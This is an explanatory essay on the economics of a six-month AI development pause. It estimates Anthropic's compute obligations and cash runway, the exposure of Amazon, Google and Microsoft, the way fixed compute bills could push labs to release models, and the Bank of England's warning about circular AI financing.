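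The companies have promised to spend much more. Microsoft has signed about $365 billion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun, and Sean puts Amazon's at $165 billion. Alphabet lists $1.08 trillion of commitments of various kinds, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). If the labs stopped paying, the cloud companies would still owe their landlords and suppliers.

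Accountants spread the price of a server over the years they expect it to work, usually five or six, and call each year's portion *depreciation*. If two-thirds of Amazon's $220 billion goes to chips and servers that last six years, the depreciation would be about $24 billion a year. That is a third of what Amazon's cloud division earns at its present rate, and Amazon would have to record it even if the machines sat idle. A six-month pause would also use up a twelfth of the chips' working life.

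Some of the money is borrowed. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the September quarter, and Amazon's has been negative over the past year. Microsoft's fell by about 23%, and the company agreed to sell $25 billion of notes, mostly to pay for data centres.

### A six-month halt at one lab

Anthropic may soon face a decision of this kind. Rijo reports that in November it told investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Crossing that threshold could trigger extra safety rules. Suppose Anthropic then released no new models and signed no new computing contracts for six months.

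Anthropic's filing of 2 November put its purchase and lease obligations for the year after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, or about $34.9 billion for half a year. At the third quarter's rate, its other costs over six months would be about $11.3 billion, excluding a large non-cash donation charge. Anthropic had about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share sale in November.

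| Anthropic's sales during the halt | Revenue | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of its cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the third-quarter level | $33.9 billion | $12 billion | 5% |
| Fall by half | $17.0 billion | $29 billion | 12% |
| Stop completely | Nothing | $46 billion | 18% |

*Obligations of $34.9 billion and other costs of $11.3 billion over six months. The figures assume that payments fall evenly through the year and that the obligations cover all of Anthropic's computing.*

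Anthropic could pay its suppliers through the halt even if every customer left on the first day. It also had $14.8 billion in undrawn credit, and Mowshowitz notes that it has spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised by October.

Anthropic could also cancel some of its bills. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion it had committed by early November is conditional or can be terminated, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Its contracts with SpaceX were priced at $1.25 billion a month in May, according to the SpaceX prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic gave its 90 days' notice when the halt began, it would save about $3.75 billion at that price.

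A much longer halt would drain Anthropic's cash, because its obligations grow. If sales and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, the company would use about $25 billion of its cash in the first year and about $72 billion in each year after that, and would run out in late 2030.

Much of the cost of a short halt would come after it ended. If Anthropic's sales would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, it would lose about $11 billion of revenue during the halt and another $48 billion over the following year because it would be growing from a lower base. This assumes that growth resumes at the same rate, which it might not if customers had moved to a competitor.

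Amazon would lose little as a supplier. Anthropic would still owe it an average of $5.5 billion for the half-year, and other customers are waiting for capacity. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said capacity is booked for 2026 and most of 2027. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have bought $3 billion more than its minimum, Amazon would lose around $1.2 billion in margin, and it could probably earn most of that from other customers.

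Amazon would lose more as a shareholder. If the halt only delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by six months, the shares would be worth a little under 5% less at a discount rate of 10% a year. Amazon would lose roughly $13 billion on its shares and convertible notes, which are worth about $289 billion at the offer price, and Google would lose about $7 billion on its shares. Permanent damage to Anthropic's business would cost both companies far more. Take-or-pay terms, which protect a cloud company's sales, would not cover these investment losses.

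Both companies would get some of this back from Anthropic's competitors. Customers who left Claude might choose Gemini or an OpenAI model running on Amazon's chips. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, and most customers to use several. If he is right, it matters fairly little to Amazon which lab pauses.

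Microsoft has less protection at OpenAI. According to leaked accounts summarised by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI that year than OpenAI received from all its customers. During a halt, Microsoft would depend on OpenAI's other investors to keep supplying money, and they invested because they expected growth.

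### A slowdown by every lab

Suppose a law, or an agreement among the labs, held every lab to its present amount of compute for six months. Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as soon as it is ready. At that rate, Amazon would add about 1.1 million chips during the pause, and the labs that had planned to use many of them would not be allowed to.

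To see how a slowdown could affect profit, suppose a cloud company normally takes in $10 billion in half a year from renting chips to labs. The chips and buildings cost $4 billion for that period whether or not anyone uses them, and electricity and other running costs add $2 billion.

| What happens | Revenue | Chips and buildings | Running costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab uses the chips and pays | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
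| The lab leaves the chips idle but pays in full | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| The lab can't pay, and others rent the chips for 20% less | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The labs leave the chips idle and can pay only half | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The labs can't pay, and nobody else wants the chips | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

*Invented numbers, in billions of dollars.*

If one well-funded lab leaves its chips idle, the cloud company makes more money than usual because it saves on electricity. If the lab fails while demand for chips is strong, the company still makes a small profit. It loses money only when the labs can't pay and nobody else wants the chips, which is much more likely if all the labs slow down together.

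The cost depends on what the slowdown covers and how long it lasts. If it stopped only the training of new models, banks and software companies could keep using existing ones, and the labs could run those models on their training chips. A limit on all use of AI would leave far more capacity unused. The length matters because Anthropic could keep paying for years, while OpenAI might need new money much sooner.

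The cloud companies' share prices would probably fall too. Their shareholders have paid for years of expected growth, and a general pause would make them doubt it. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 12% after its September-quarter results disappointed investors, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. The company lost over $500 billion of market value, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026), which is more than three times what Google's stake in Anthropic was worth at the listing. Amazon's shares fell by more than 7% in after-hours trading the next day, despite its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*).

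Voluntary restraint is hard to arrange because Anthropic's cloud investors have most reason to resist the kind of slowdown it would accept. Anthropic has indicated that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and a pause by every lab would hurt those investors much more than a pause by Anthropic alone.

### Why fixed bills push a lab to keep growing

A lab that has signed large contracts needs to grow even if no investor asks it to. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that to pay for its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". As of June 2026, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reports, and around 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage.

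A compute bill that is already fixed can change whether it makes sense for a lab to delay a model, even though economists usually advise people to ignore sunk costs, money they can't get back whatever they do. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion over six months and need $3 billion of compute. A six-month delay would cost the lab $2 billion of profit if it rented compute only as needed, but the whole $5 billion if it had already promised to pay for the compute. Suppose the lab also expected a rushed release to lead to $3 billion of lawsuits and lost customers. It would delay if it rented as needed, but release the model if it had already promised to pay.

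The danger is greater when a lab is close to failing. A lab with $20 billion in the bank and $25 billion of bills will go bankrupt unless it finds new money. If releasing a risky model gives it a chance of survival, its owners gain if the release succeeds, while creditors and the public bear most of the losses if it ends in disaster. Anthropic is far from this position, but a lab that borrowed heavily and then lost customers could reach it.

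Labs could stop more easily if they rented compute on short contracts, but these are expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost much more than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not publish the difference, but if the premium were 50%, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, about $1.7 billion less.

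Fixed contracts do help safety in one way, because a lab that pauses a release still has the chips and can use them to test models or do safety research at no extra cost. If the lab must pay for 100,000 chips either way, its safety team may get many more of them during a pause than in a normal month.

### Whether the cloud companies could absorb a pause

The cloud investors are probably the companies in this business best able to survive a pause. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Alphabet had operating income of $40.6 billion in the September quarter, of which Google Cloud supplied $11.1 billion. The rest of the company made more than $29 billion, much of it from search advertising. OpenAI has no comparable second business, and a venture fund with half its money in one lab might never recover if that lab failed.

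Ordinary cloud customers would also keep paying. A hospital needs to store its records whether or not AI advances, and customers other than OpenAI accounted for more than 90% of Microsoft's revenue last fiscal year. The data centres would keep much of their value, because a building with a grid connection can serve for decades and hold several generations of chips. The chips, however, age quickly and are of little use for storing records.

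A pause might leave the cloud companies with more cash for a while. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to September 2026, and it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. If it had spent a quarter less, its free cash flow would have been about $10 billion instead of minus $42 billion. Amazon couldn't make such a cut immediately, because it has signed leases and ordered chips, but it could stop adding projects.

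Microsoft may already be doing something similar on a small scale. Scott cites press reports, unconfirmed by Microsoft, that the company is pulling back from riskier deals with smaller companies that rent out AI chips. It reportedly won't use an option to more than double its arrangement with one of them, Nscale, at a data centre in Texas. Options like this make a slowdown cheaper because a company can let them lapse.

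These facts make it unlikely that a six-month pause would ruin Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but the companies might still oppose one. A company that could survive losing $20 billion would still want to avoid the loss, and would have enough money to lobby against the rule. But because its survival is not at stake, its customers, or a government that offers something in return, could at least persuade it to accept a pause.

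The argument also gets weaker every year that spending grows faster than profit. Microsoft could have written off its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, made in 2019, without much trouble. Its commitments under leases that have not yet started now exceed a year's revenue on their own.

### Borrowing, and the Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the rapid growth of AI financing was making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Its *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The warning covers the whole AI industry, not only the cloud investors' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic.

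The Bank of England estimated that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put these companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It covers Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as well as the three cloud investors. The figure is not a forecast of losses, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026), and the companies will presumably meet most of these obligations.

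Circular financing can spread a loss because several companies depend on the same customers. Suppose a lab stops paying for a data centre that a cloud company has leased from a developer, who built it with a loan from an insurance company. A financially strong cloud company would keep paying the rent and take the loss, but a weaker tenant might stop, and the developer could then default on the loan. The insurer, unsure which of its other loans depend on AI, might stop lending to all developers, including those who build warehouses and flats. The more opaque the contracts are, the more likely lenders are to stop lending in this way.

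So far this has not happened. Investors' expectations of what AI companies would earn swung repeatedly during 2026, but the Bank found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had held up well. The cloud companies' large profits are one reason for confidence. But some of that profit comes from labs that pay with investors' money, so profits might shrink when lenders most need them.

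A universal owner has reason to worry about a slowdown even if no AI model ever harms anyone. It owns shares and bonds of the labs, the cloud companies and the chipmakers, as well as shares in the banks and insurers that lend to them. If customers bought less AI than the industry expected, it could lose on all of these together. A cloud investor would not bear the other companies' losses, so it has less reason than a universal owner to limit its borrowing.

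This second concern doesn't always favour a pause. If universal owners could have chosen in 2023, they might well have preferred a slower build-out with less debt. Now that the debt exists, a sudden stop could cause the crash they fear. Suppose an abrupt pause today had a one-in-four chance of causing a crash that cost a pension fund 10% of its value, an expected loss of 2.5%, and that two more years of borrowing would double the damage from a crash to 20%. If the chance of a crash was then one in five, the expected loss from carrying on would be 4%, and the fund would be better off financially if the pause came now. If the chance was one in ten, the expected loss would be 2%, and it would be better off carrying on.

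Nobody knows these probabilities. A universal owner would probably do best with a slowdown that companies expected early enough to sign fewer leases and borrow less. Such a slowdown might come too late if a lab discovered next month that a model was dangerous.

### What would show that spending changes safety decisions

The claim that sunk spending makes labs less careful so far rests mostly on theory. Fast growth is poor evidence for it, because a lab with no fixed bills would also want to grow. Better evidence could come from the timing of safety tests around the start of large contracts. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft started in November 2026, and OpenAI is due to start using a large block of Amazon's chips in 2027. The companies set such dates long before they knew which models would be ready or how safe they would be, so if labs regularly shortened their safety tests in the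 months before a large new bill, and not at other times, the bills would be a likely cause.

Researchers would need many such cases, and the leading labs release only a handful of major models a year. Internal documents could settle the question sooner. A board paper that compared the cost of unused chips with the benefit of more testing would show that managers took the spending into account. If the board then released the model against the advice of the lab's testers, that would be strong evidence that the spending changed the decision. If a lab left capacity it had paid for idle for months, or gave it to its safety team, the critics' case would look much weaker.

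Future contracts might provide a more direct test. A lab could ask for a clause that suspended its minimum payments for six months if an independent evaluator found a model too dangerous to release. The cloud company would charge for the clause because it would bear part of the cost of a pause. If the price was low and labs bought it, fixed bills would be a fairly easy problem to solve. If a cloud company refused to sell the clause at any reasonable price, that would be good evidence that it strongly feared a pause.
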